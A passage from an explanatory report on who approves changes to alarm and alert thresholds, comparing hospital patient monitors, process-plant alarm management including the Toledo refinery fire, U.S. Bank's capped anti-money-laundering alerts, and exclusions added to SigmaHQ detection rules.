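Philips still relies on the Yale study. Its evidence sheet, *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2026), summarises the results fairly and calls the reduction "modest". Before the software arrived, about 63% of nurses spent at least a fifth of their time on alarms that needed no action, but Philips' web page *Alarm Management* misreports this as 63% agreeing that they spend less time on such alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, another 2026 review, also cites Ruppel and colleagues and suggests alarm advisor systems as a remedy.

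Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days and compared its 62 nurses with 53 in three other units. Afterwards, 76% of nurses in the checklist unit adjusted limits as needed, compared with 59% in the others. Response times to medium-priority alarms fell from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds.

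This study had a control group, but its results are strange. The controls' average number of repeated medium-priority alarms was 18.19 (standard deviation 5.74) on both days of observation, and several other figures also match exactly. Two separate days in busy units would rarely produce identical figures, so the comparison needs confirmation. More frequent adjustment is also an improvement only if the new limits are right, and Topçu and colleagues do not report how many events were missed.

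Small changes to an alarm limit can have large effects. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan neonatal unit, cites earlier findings that lowering the low oxygen limit from 90% to 85% can cut alarms by 75%. In the Kenyan unit, most alarms came from readings above the upper limit of 95%. A high reading is a warning for a premature baby receiving extra oxygen, because too much oxygen can damage the eyes. It is reassuring for a baby breathing ordinary air, and the study recommends no upper limit for these babies. The same reading and alarm count can therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on whether the baby is on oxygen, which the nurse knows.

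*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports one project in which changing heart and breathing rate limits by about 15% removed up to 43% of alarms that needed no action, though it advises caution about the evidence. The Yale reductions look small by comparison, which is consistent with nurses rarely having seen the prompt.

### Who may change a limit

In 2013, the Joint Commission announced that hospitals would need written policies on their most important alarms by January 2016. Each hospital had to decide when staff may change alarm settings or disable alarms, and who has the authority to set, change or turn off the limits. In a 2012 Commission survey, 70% of respondents thought their hospital managed alarms effectively, but fewer than half had an organisation-wide process for doing so.

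The Joint Commission has since replaced its National Patient Safety Goals with a new chapter, the *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The new chapter keeps the list of required policies almost word for word, but its alarm goal no longer includes separate items on making alarms a leadership priority and on training staff. The hospital still chooses who holds each kind of authority.

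The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Patient Care Alarm Systems*, a policy last reviewed in 2019, allows only service personnel to change a unit's default alarm limits, and only on a physician's order. Clinicians may adjust limits for an individual patient, but only a physician can direct them to discontinue an alarm. The stricter rule for defaults makes sense because a change affects every patient who later occupies those beds. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* describes a project in which a transplant and cardiac unit switched off ten alarms and other signals by default, including the alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. As the title indicates, this did not solve the unit's alarm fatigue.

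The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Hospital Clinical Alarms* (2016) adds an approved range, with a low and a high limit for each measurement, such as 50 and 120 beats a minute for heart rate and 90% for low oxygen. Staff must consult a physician and obtain an order to go outside those limits. In practice, the rule mostly restricts loosening. Staff can raise the low oxygen limit to 92% without an order, but they need one to lower it to 88%, Yale's default. The result is much the same as when a Lumar customer lets thresholds tighten freely and reviews only the loosening.

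The monitor enforces only some of these rules. In an archived configuration manual, Philips restricts changes to default settings to people who have a password and the institution's authorisation. A nurse can change an individual patient's limit without a password by pressing "Apply", whether or not a physician has ordered the change. The manual only reminds users to follow hospital policy. Philips' undated white paper *An action Plan* acknowledges that unsanctioned adjustments can be part of the alarm problem.

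Three details in the monitor's manual also blur the boundaries between the levels of authority:

- Nurses cannot edit high-priority limits directly in the alarm limits window. But if they move a medium-priority limit past the high-priority one, the monitor moves the high-priority limit to match. Suppose the two low oxygen limits are 90% and 80%. A nurse who lowers the first to 78% also lowers the second to 78%.
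- Setting the high oxygen limit to 100% turns that alarm off, and the usual "alarms off" symbol does not appear. A nurse with authority to adjust limits can therefore switch off an alarm without appearing to.
- A limit set through Alarm Advisor lasts until someone changes it. UTMB's policy describes patient limits as typically returning to the defaults at discharge, but a hospital can configure the monitor to keep the most recent settings instead. The next patient would then start with limits that a nurse chose for someone else.

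### Whether a prompt helps or invites loosening

One argument for a prompt is that busy nurses may not adjust limits at all. Ruppel and colleagues write that interruptions, competing demands and alarm fatigue can stop nurses from noticing patterns in their patients' alarms. They cite *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that nurses do not customise heart rate limits enough to reduce alarms. An unadjusted limit may be just as wrong as a loosened one, and its constant alarms can keep staff from noticing a more serious alarm.

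The bedside is also an unusually good place for an approval gate. A nurse can look at the patient, ask how they feel and check whether the sensor has slipped. In the standard message, the instruction to check the patient comes before any mention of the limit. Approval takes seconds, so requiring it barely delays a justified change.

However, the first trigger can respond to the very patients who need more attention. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* notes that a deteriorating patient's oxygen may fluctuate around the limit and set off the alarm repeatedly. It also found that very few patients had high alarm rates throughout their stay. Most had both noisy and quiet periods, and the noisy periods could be clinically relevant. Permanently changing the limit is a poor response to a temporary burst of alarms, particularly if a loose sensor or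 a deteriorating patient is causing it.

Small changes to a limit can add up. In a hypothetical case, a patient's oxygen saturation starts at 90% and falls by one point every eight hours, and the low limit is 88%. After 16 hours the reading hovers around the limit, the nurse silences the alarm five times and the window opens. The patient seems comfortable, so the nurse lowers the limit to 86%. Sixteen hours later the same thing happens on another shift, and a second nurse lowers it to 84%. After two days the reading is 84%, and a third nurse lowers the limit to 82%. The alarm is now silent even though the reading is four points below the original limit.

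Each nurse made a small change after checking the patient, but none of them could easily see the whole decline. Alarm Advisor's chart initially covers one and a half times the chosen time window, or 45 minutes with Yale's settings, during which this patient's oxygen falls by about a tenth of a point. Nurses can switch to a longer chart, but may not when they are busy. Alarm Advisor shows the current limit but not the unit's default, so the third nurse would see 84% as the starting point.

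Toledo's rule would stop this at the first step, because it requires an order for any low oxygen limit under 90%. But a patient with chronic lung disease whose usual reading is 88% would also need an order. A hospital could reduce the number of such orders by letting nurses move a limit a few points in total from the default without one. It could also make loosened limits expire at the end of a shift, and reword the message to mention the sensor and the default limit. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) argues more broadly that customising alarms should not fall to individual nurses alone, and recommends unit policies and routine reviews of alarm data.

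Hospitals already have a way to look for events that alarms missed without relying on alarm data. The Joint Commission's 2026 goals require a committee to review resuscitation cases, and suggest that it look at how often early warning signs preceded a cardiac arrest outside intensive care. The committee could also check which alarm limits were in force beforehand for every monitored patient, and whether someone had loosened them. The hospital would need to save a record of limit changes outside the bedside monitor, because the monitor erases its alarm history when the patient is discharged.

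## Alarm settings in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants keep a lasting record of their alarm settings, which bedside monitors lack. For each alarm, the plant records its purpose, what happens if nobody responds, how long the operator has to respond and the value at which the alarm should fire. A permanent change goes through management of change, a documented review and authorisation that serves as the approval gate.

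The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and the international standard IEC 62682 govern this work. According to IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the first edition of IEC 62682 adapted the 2009 version of ISA-18.2, and the current edition includes changes from the 2016 version. ISA-18.2 leaves a specific management-of-change procedure out of its scope, and IEC 62682 includes only some requirements and recommendations for one. Each site therefore writes its own rules, including who may authorise which changes, in a document called an alarm philosophy. As at the bedside, authority depends on the setting, and operators may adjust some limits by hand.

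### What the plant records for each alarm

Engineers call a threshold a setpoint and the work of justifying it rationalisation. *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, a page from the safety consultancy exida, lists what a plant documents for each alarm: the cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond, along with settings such as the limit and priority. The results go into a master alarm database, which is the plant's approved baseline of alarms and their settings.

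An alarm must leave the operator enough time to respond, which limits how far anyone can loosen it. The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, which reproduces the IEC definitions, defines allowable response time as the longest the operator can take to act after the alarm sounds and still avoid the consequence.

In a hypothetical example, a drum overflows at 100% full, its level rises by at most 2 points a minute, and an operator needs eight minutes to find the cause and get a valve closed. The level could rise 16 points in that time, so the alarm setpoint can be no higher than 84%. A reviewer can calculate this limit without any record of past overflows. The approvers in the IT and hospital cases had mostly past readings and alarms to work from, which do not show how much delay is safe. The calculation depends on accurate inputs, though, and eight minutes may be too little for an operator who is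 handling other alarms.

### One change from request to record

The drum's alarm currently fires at 80%. Ordinary swings in level set it off several times a shift, and an operator asks for 88%.

ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) describes a process in which a recommended change enters at a stage called identification and then goes to rationalisation, where an engineer and an experienced operator check the request against the alarm's record. For example, they reject a requested setting of 88% because it would give the operator six minutes to respond, and the operator needs eight. They propose 83%, which leaves eight and a half minutes.

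The person named in the site's rules then authorises 83%, and the plant files the reason with the decision. Staff tell the operators about the new setpoint because they now have a minute and a half less to respond. IEC has requirements for training on modified alarms and for testing "highly managed" alarms, a class that plants handle more strictly. Finally, someone enters 83% in both the control system and the master alarm database. If they forget the database, the next audit will report the change as unauthorised.

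Reviewing each change individually takes a lot of work at the start. *The Importance and Role of Management of Change* puts the number of changes in a rationalisation project in the tens of thousands. At five minutes each, 20,000 changes would take one reviewer about 42 working weeks. After that, a plant can expect far fewer changes, so individual review is practical there, but not for software that recalculates 10,000 thresholds every night.

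### Alarms and automatic trips

An operator alarm protects the plant only if someone acts on it, while an automatic trip closes a valve or shuts down equipment without human action. The IEC alarm management standard covers the alarms that the safety systems behind these trips send to operators. A separate standard, IEC 61511-1, covers the design and management of the safety systems themselves.

Plants have good reason to control trip settings more strictly than alarm settings. If the drum had a trip that closed its inlet at 95%, setting the alarm too high might cause an unplanned shutdown, but the trip could still prevent an overflow. If the trip were also set too high, the drum might have no automatic protection left. A self-tuning monitor that proposes alarm setpoints should therefore be unable to change trip settings.

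### Limits computed from plant data

Statistical methods can also produce a proposed setpoint. A common one uses past readings from normal operation and from upsets to calculate how often each possible limit would raise a false alarm or miss an upset. In the table, the drum's normal readings average 70% and its upset readings average 85%. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

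| Limit | Normal readings that raise a false alarm | Upset readings missed | Time before overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 12.5 minutes |
| 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.25 minutes |
| 80% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 10 minutes |
| 83% | 0.5% | 34.5% | 8.5 minutes |
| 88% | 0.02% | 72.6% | 6 minutes |

To choose among them, the method minimises the average cost of errors per reading:

cost = (1 − *u*) × *F* × *p* + *u* × *M* × *q*

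*u* is the share of readings that come from upsets, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a miss. In the table, *p* is the false alarm rate and *q* is the miss rate.

Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from an upset. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best limit is 89%, which misses 79% of upset readings. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best limit is 77.5%. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the best limit is about 74%, and 23% of normal readings raise false alarms. A person has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and in this example that decision moves the limit by 15 percentage points.

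The method also treats each reading separately. In a drum that keeps filling, a "missed" reading usually just delays the alarm, because the level will eventually cross the limit. The time before overflow is a better guide in that case than the error rates. They are more useful for a measurement that settles at an abnormal value, such as the vibration of a worn pump.

A related method is to keep the limit and calculate a delay. If the drum's level is read once a minute, the alarm could wait for three readings in a row above 80%. If readings were independent, three in a row taken during normal operation would all exceed 80% by chance about once in 85,000 tries. Real levels change gradually, so consecutive readings tend to be similar and the benefit is smaller. The delay takes two minutes, which leaves exactly the eight minutes the operator needs. The reviewers could reasonably have chosen this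 delay instead of a limit of 83%.

A plant can have people review a computed limit or let the software apply it. If the limit is submitted as a recommended change, it goes through rationalisation like any other request. The IEC vocabulary also includes the "adaptive alarm", whose setpoint an algorithm changes directly, and IEC has plants use the alarm philosophy to list the advanced techniques they have approved. For the drum, the response time sets the upper end of an approved range, so the algorithm could move the setpoint but never above 84%.

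### Comparing live settings with the record

A review cannot stop someone from changing a setting without asking. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) names a lack of management-of-change procedures as the reason alarm settings change from one operator to the next. Plants check for such changes with software that compares the live settings with the master alarm database and lists the differences. Control Engineering's *New utility from TiPS defends against harmful alarm system changes* describes one such tool, designed to catch alarms that staff disable during a start-up and never reset.

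A person can resolve each difference, or the software can restore the authorised value, which the standards call enforcement. Automatic restoration makes most sense when someone has loosened an alarm, since the likely result of a mistake is some false alarms. If an operator has temporarily tightened the drum's alarm to watch the drum more closely, restoring the old value would loosen the alarm during a problem. A plant could have the software reverse loosening automatically and only report tightening.

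The comparison may not cover every setting. According to exida, which sells software for this purpose, the audit reports built into the DeltaV control system cover the most commonly used settings: the limit, the priority and whether the alarm is enabled. An alarm can have more than ten settings, and reading all of them over the network adds traffic and licence costs. If someone gave the drum's alarm a ten-minute delay, it would sound too late to prevent an overflow. A report on those three settings would not show the delay, but a fuller snapshot of the configuration could.

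Even a complete audit shows only that the live settings match the authorised ones. Stauffer (2020), in *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, therefore argues that auditing supports management of change but cannot make up for failures in it. A threshold that drifted through small approved changes would pass every audit, and detecting the drift requires the earlier values. Process Industry Informer warns against keeping the alarm database in a spreadsheet because overwriting a cell destroys the old value and leaves no audit trail.

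An unauthorised change to an alarm setting can last until the next check. The US rules for hazardous-liquid pipelines, published in the eCFR, require operators to identify safety-related points with inhibited alarms at least once a month. Operators must also verify safety-related setpoints when they calibrate or change the instruments, and at least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months. An operator could meet that minimum and still have a wrong setpoint in force for over a year, whereas software that checks every night would find it the next day.

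### Shelving and the Toledo refinery fire

Operators sometimes need to silence an alarm they already know about without changing its setpoint. They can shelve it, which hides the alarm until the control system brings it back automatically, usually after a set time. The automatic return keeps a temporary decision from becoming permanent because someone forgot to reverse it, as can happen with security-rule exclusions that have no expiry date. Plants can prohibit shelving for some high-priority or safety alarms. The IEC has requirements for recording shelved alarms and also addresses shift changes, when the operator who shelved an alarm goes home.

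An expiry time on a shelved alarm does not help if the alarm is needed before the time runs out. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes an operator who shelved two high-level alarms on a tower as it filled with naphtha, a flammable liquid. The tower then overflowed into a drum that normally held only gas. Two employees drained the drum onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire and killed them. The day's events also caused about $597 million in property damage, including loss of use.

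The CSB names the alarm system as one of five factors that contributed to the fire, so it does not blame the shelving alone. The other factors include inadequate overflow protection and the failure to shut the unit down. A leak earlier that morning had upset several units, and the control system recorded 3,712 alarms in the next 12 hours, about five a minute. Under industry guidance, more than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood that an operator can't handle effectively.

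The drum's own high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., and an operator radioed the workers outside seven minutes later. The console received 55 alarms in that time. The drum's alarm had the correct colour for high priority, but the operator was too overwhelmed for the colour to help. The CSB concludes that with fewer alarms, the operators might have recognised where the liquid was coming from and stopped it.

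This is evidence that too many alarms are harmful, and it counts against a gate that slows the removal of useless ones. In a plant, many alarms become useless only when equipment shuts down. State-based alarming switches to different settings when the equipment's operating state changes, and a plant can review those settings in advance, when nobody is under pressure. The Toledo refinery already used some state-based alarming, but not enough to prevent the alarm flood.

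The refinery's usual alarm performance figures gave little warning. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The refinery's system was in flood for 0.18% of January and 0.30% of February, but for 69% of the day of the fire. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could meet the target even if a single operator faced a flood for most of a shift.

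The CSB recommended that ISA add targets for individual alarm floods, including their duration and peak alarm rate. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA intends to do so, though the recommendation was still open that May. It also reports that the refinery's new owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

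## Tuning transaction alerts in banks

Banks monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. A bank may never learn that it missed a launderer, whereas a refinery soon finds out when a drum overflows without an alarm. Banks also have no equivalent of the operator's response time, which limits how far a refinery can loosen a threshold. They have to look for misses, for example through below-threshold sampling.

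U.S. Bank sampled transactions that fell below its alert thresholds for about five years. When the results showed that its monitoring was too loose, the bank stopped sampling. In 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to pay $613 million in penalties for this and other failures (*Form 8-K*, 2018).

### From transaction to alert

A monitoring system checks transactions against a set of rules, which banks often call scenarios. Each scenario describes a pattern and sets thresholds for it, such as a minimum amount of money and a minimum number of transactions. One common scenario looks for structuring, in which a customer splits up cash deposits to avoid the report that US banks must file when someone's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Another looks for money that leaves an account soon after it arrives.

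When a customer's activity crosses the thresholds, the system raises an alert and an investigator decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds or have no lawful purpose. A report does not prove a crime, so a bank counts as misses the transactions that its investigators would have reported. Most of the system's alerts fire above a set value, so lowering the threshold tightens the monitor.

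### How calibration software proposes a threshold

Oracle's *Using Automated Scenario Calibration* (2025) is the manual for software that recommends thresholds from a bank's past transactions. An analyst picks a scenario, sets its thresholds low and runs it on past dates, which produces events that the normal thresholds would have ignored. The analyst then chooses which amounts or counts to tune, checks the distribution of values and selects a method for removing extreme ones, such as excluding anything more than three standard deviations from the average.

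The software then computes a threshold for each measure at three levels of customer risk. By default, it uses the 85th percentile for the riskiest customers, the 90th for the middle group and the 95th for the rest, so riskier customers trigger alerts at lower values. Another option sets the threshold at the highest peak within a range of percentiles.

Neither method uses investigators' findings about which transactions were suspicious. A percentile sets the share of events that will raise alerts, so it is a better guide to workload than to risk. The resulting threshold also depends heavily on the analyst's earlier choices. Suppose 1,000 past events exceed a starting value of $5,000 and 3,000 exceed a starting value of $2,000. For the same transactions, a threshold at the 90th percentile would flag 100 events with the $5,000 starting value and 300 with the $2,000 one. If the analyst removes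 the largest 5% of events as extreme values, the 95th percentile of the remainder is only about the 90th percentile of the full set, and the number of alerts nearly doubles.

In the manual, an administrator sets up the software and an analyst tunes the thresholds. The last step displays the recommended thresholds, but the manual doesn't name anyone who must approve them, so the bank has to add its own approval gate. The approver should see the starting value, the analyst's other choices, and some evidence of what the proposed threshold would miss.

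### Sampling below the threshold

To get that evidence, the bank draws a random sample of transactions from a band just below the threshold. Investigators review each one as if it had raised an alert. The bank then uses the share they would report as its estimate for the whole band.

In an invented example, 10,000 transactions fall just under a threshold in a year. Investigators review 200 of them and find 10 suspicious, or 5%, so they estimate that about 500 of the 10,000 are suspicious. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence range is wide, about 270 to 900 by the Wilson interval, a standard formula for estimating a share. Reviewing 800 transactions and finding the same 5% would narrow the range to about 370 to 670.

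Whether 5% justifies a lower threshold depends on how long reviews take. If each review takes an hour, covering the whole band would take 10,000 hours, or about 20 hours for each suspicious transaction, though the true figure could be anywhere from 11 to 37 hours. Banks could reasonably disagree about whether this is worth doing or whether the same hours would catch more suspicious transactions elsewhere.

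The bank learns nothing from this sample about transactions further from the threshold. Suppose another 990,000 transactions lie below the band and one in 1,000 of them is suspicious. That group would contain 990 suspicious transactions, nearly twice as many as the band. A random sample of 200 from it would have an 82% chance of finding none. If it found none, the bank could rule out only rates above about 1.5%, which would still allow for nearly 15,000 suspicious transactions. Banks find more suspicious transactions per review by sampling near the threshold, but a launderer who knows roughly where the threshold is can stay well below it.

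Some transactions never reach the monitoring system, so sampling below a threshold cannot find them. U.S. Bank let non-customers send Western Union transfers from its branches, but its system did not monitor those transfers. In 2012 they made up about half of the bank's 1.1 million Western Union transactions.

A bank can look for such gaps with information from outside the monitor. If a grand jury subpoenas a customer's records, for example, the bank can check whether its system ever raised an alert on that customer. In 2010, U.S. Bank employees proposed reviewing accounts named in subpoenas and other legal demands, and expected this to add 340 alerts a month. The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme replied that this was not practical until the bank had the staff, and the bank did not adopt the proposal then.

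### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

At U.S. Bank, people set the alert limits, not self-tuning software. This account comes from a statement of facts that U.S. Bancorp accepted as true, included in a company filing with its Justice Department agreement. In 2004, the bank began using a system called SearchSpace, which scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of flagging every transaction above a set score. A tuning committee cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

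If a bank investigates a fixed number of alerts, its alert threshold drifts upward as transaction volume grows. A bank that investigates the 500 highest scores among a million transactions covers the top 0.05%. At two million transactions, the same 500 alerts cover only the top 0.025%, so a transaction needs a higher score to raise an alert.

The committee usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators' time was better spent on the bank's 22 separate rules, called Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts, which weakened that justification. The bank acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that the limits increasingly depended on staffing. In 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers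 (some possibly counted twice), and the bank investigated fewer than 100.

Each month, employees sampled a few items that were less than 10% outside the alert threshold. By October 2009, they had reviewed 47 items and filed reports on 17. The programme's head gave the rate as 26% in a memo, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. Given the small sample, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%.

Later results were worse. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that by November 2011, an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to reports. The statement of facts gives a range of 30% to 80% across the four Queries the bank sampled. At 50%, investigators would file one report for every two reviews, compared with one for every 20 in the invented example, so leaving the threshold there is hard to justify.

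Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but did not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012, the bank stopped sampling. According to the committee's minutes, it did so because most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold and come under review anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation had based it on a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers crossed the threshold, and it did not account for the delay in reviewing those who did. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because he knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to see them.

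A new head of the programme arrived that July and ordered an end to the fixed number of SearchSpace alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the fixed number with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. An approver who looked only at the settings would have seen what looked like proper thresholds. The caps on Queries lasted until 2014.

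### What the limits missed, and the penalties

The bank later re-examined transactions from the six months before it fixed each problem. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN links 1,528 of the late reports to the suppressed alerts. Because the review covered only six-month periods, the full number of misses was probably much higher.

The review led to about one report for every 11 alerts, far below the 50% rate in the earlier samples. The review covered a different mix of activity, including Western Union transfers and high-risk customers, so the rates are not directly comparable. The gap is still a good reason not to apply the rate from a narrow band to everything below it.

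News reports of the penalties can be confusing because the authorities gave credit for one another's fines.

| Authority | Announced penalty | Amount after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $528 million | $453 million |
| OCC | $75 million | $75 million |
| FinCEN | $185 million | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million | $15 million |
| Total | $803 million | $613 million |

The alert limits were only one reason for these penalties. The Justice Department also charged the company with failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business, and FinCEN's case included thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution for two years. In a separate action, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his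 tenure.

### When the approver also wants fewer alerts

U.S. Bank had much of what an approval gate needs, including evidence about what its monitor missed and a committee that met to decide on changes. The committee could loosen the monitor without spending anything, but tightening it required investigators that the bank would not hire. In December 2009 and again the following April, the programme's head asked his superior for a meeting about staffing. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators. Geoffrey Berman, the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, accused the bank of running the programme "on the cheap" in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

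Self-tuning software would not have solved this. It could have proposed lower thresholds every month, but the committee would have had to reject them each time for lack of staff. Software that proposed higher thresholds would have given the bank a technical justification for what it already wanted to do.

Approval by someone more senior would have helped only if that person had accurate information. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the alert caps and the risk of missed reports. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to the caps before the presentation.

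In the bank's defence, every monitoring team has limited staff, and alerts are useful only if someone investigates them. A temporary limit may be sensible while a bank hires people. The proposed version of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* would have forbidden banks from using a lack of resources to review alerts as a reason to change their monitoring, but the final version dropped this ban. FinCEN has been stricter, and had told the industry before the U.S. Bank case that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless.

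A bank could reduce the conflict of interest by deciding in advance what sampling result would require it to lower a threshold. For example, if investigators would report more than 20% of a sample, the bank would have to lower the threshold unless an executive outside the compliance department signed an exception. The bank should also require approval to reduce or end the sampling. U.S. Bank's decision to stop sampling in April 2012 changed no threshold, so a gate that covered only threshold changes would not have applied to it.

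### Independent validation and records that an examiner can replay

Independent validation means that someone who does not run or tune the monitor tests whether it works. The OCC found in 2008 that U.S. Bank had not properly validated SearchSpace. By 2010 the bank had validated it, but the person who did so was also responsible for the system, and the OCC recommended an independent validation. Instead, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validations himself and asked a colleague to sign that he had read them, assuring the colleague that his signature did not vouch for anything. The manager thought outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. Starting in 2015, the bank spent more than $200 million improving its programme.

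A real validator would choose the sample below the threshold instead of leaving that to the tuning team. They would also compare the bank's full list of products with the data that reaches the monitor, which should have revealed the missing Western Union transfers.

The statement of facts also says that management should document why its thresholds suit the bank's risks. U.S. Bank's minutes gave a reason for ending its sampling, but it was misleading. A written reason is not enough without figures that someone else can check. If the minutes had listed the sampled customers and how many later crossed the threshold, an examiner could have seen that fewer than half did.

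To make a decision replayable, a bank needs to keep the transactions, the old and proposed settings, the list of sampled cases and the investigators' conclusions. An examiner can then run both thresholds on the same data and compare the results with what the approver saw. Oracle's software can save each analysis as a new version, but it also lets the analyst reuse an old version and erase its results. A bank that relies on these records should save a new version every time.

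### The US rules in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from wrong or misused models. The documents they withdrew include the main 2011 guidance, which many banks know as SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Compliance manuals that still cite either one are out of date.

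The new guidance covers validation, monitoring and governance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's definition of a model leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A hand-set threshold for cash deposits would probably fall outside the guidance, but software that uses percentiles and standard deviations to choose that threshold might fall within it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a language-model agent that a bank used to propose thresholds. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

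Independent testing has a firmer legal basis. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in this area, requires banks to have an independent audit function to test their anti-money-laundering programmes, and new guidance cannot remove that duty. But enforcement may become more lenient. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April that would let regulators bring certain actions against a bank that had properly established its programme only over the most serious failures in running it. The public had until 9 June to comment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Hidden alert caps on the scale of U.S. Bank's would probably still count as serious, but a poorly justified change to one threshold might not.

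New York has stricter requirements in Part 504, a regulation that took effect in January 2017, before the U.S. Bank settlement. It appears to remain in force, since the text in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* is current to March 2025 and there is no sign of a later repeal. Part 504 applies to New York-chartered banks, licensed branches of foreign banks, and state-licensed check cashers and money transmitters, but not to national banks such as U.S. Bank.

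The version on Justia requires these institutions to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test the monitoring programme before and after implementation, and keep checking whether the thresholds are still relevant. They must also have procedures to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". The board or a senior officer must confirm by 15 April each year that the programme complies. The section titled *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding* requires the institution to keep the supporting records for five years so that the regulator can examine them.

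Part 504 does not name who must approve a threshold change. A bank could apparently give that authority to the head of the monitoring team, as long as its procedures control the change and leave a record for auditors. The annual confirmation makes senior people answerable for the whole programme, but they can sign it without seeing any of the individual changes.

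## Exclusions in security detection rules

Security teams often loosen a monitor by adding an exclusion rather than changing a threshold. An exclusion is a condition under which a detection rule does not raise an alert. A person usually decides on each exclusion and has a good reason for it. The history of one large public collection of rules shows how these decisions add up over nine years.

A detection rule describes a pattern in log records, which computers write when a program starts, a user logs in or a file changes. One rule alerts when someone deletes or disables important Windows scheduled tasks, including those of the computer's antivirus software. Upgrades to that software also remove and re-create its tasks, so each upgrade set off false alarms. In December 2022, a maintainer added an exclusion for the type of account that performs the upgrades.

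An exclusion, like a looser threshold, makes a rule alert on fewer events. But a looser threshold still catches the most extreme events, whereas an exclusion silences the rule for every event that fits its condition, however serious. Exclusions also have no numerical scale, so a team can't simply set a ceiling, as it could for a processor-use threshold.

### Who approves the changes

SigmaHQ, the project behind the collection, publishes more than 3,000 rules in a common format called Sigma. Hundreds of people have contributed to the project, and many security products use the rules. Security Onion, an open-source monitoring platform, updates its copy of the rules automatically every day. An exclusion that one maintainer accepts can therefore reach organisations where nobody reviewed it, including some that never ran the software that caused the false alarms.

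People, not a self-tuning monitor, made these changes, so the case tests whether human approval of each step prevents drift. Adaptive thresholds can't provide this test because they usually change without approval.

A contributor's change takes effect when someone with authority over the rule collection accepts it. According to SigmaHQ's *Rule Creation Guide*, software checks each submission for syntax errors, compliance with project standards and false positives. The guide lists no check for attacks that the revised rule would stop catching. SigmaHQ also invites users to report false positives and suggest new rules, but the invitation does not mention missed attacks.

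Some submissions are labeled as needing a second review. Ecosyste.ms' *SigmaHQ/sigma issues and pull requests* lists one, titled "Add Image to avoid FP". It is unclear how many exclusions received a second review, so some may have come from a maintainer acting alone.

### What maintainers added and removed

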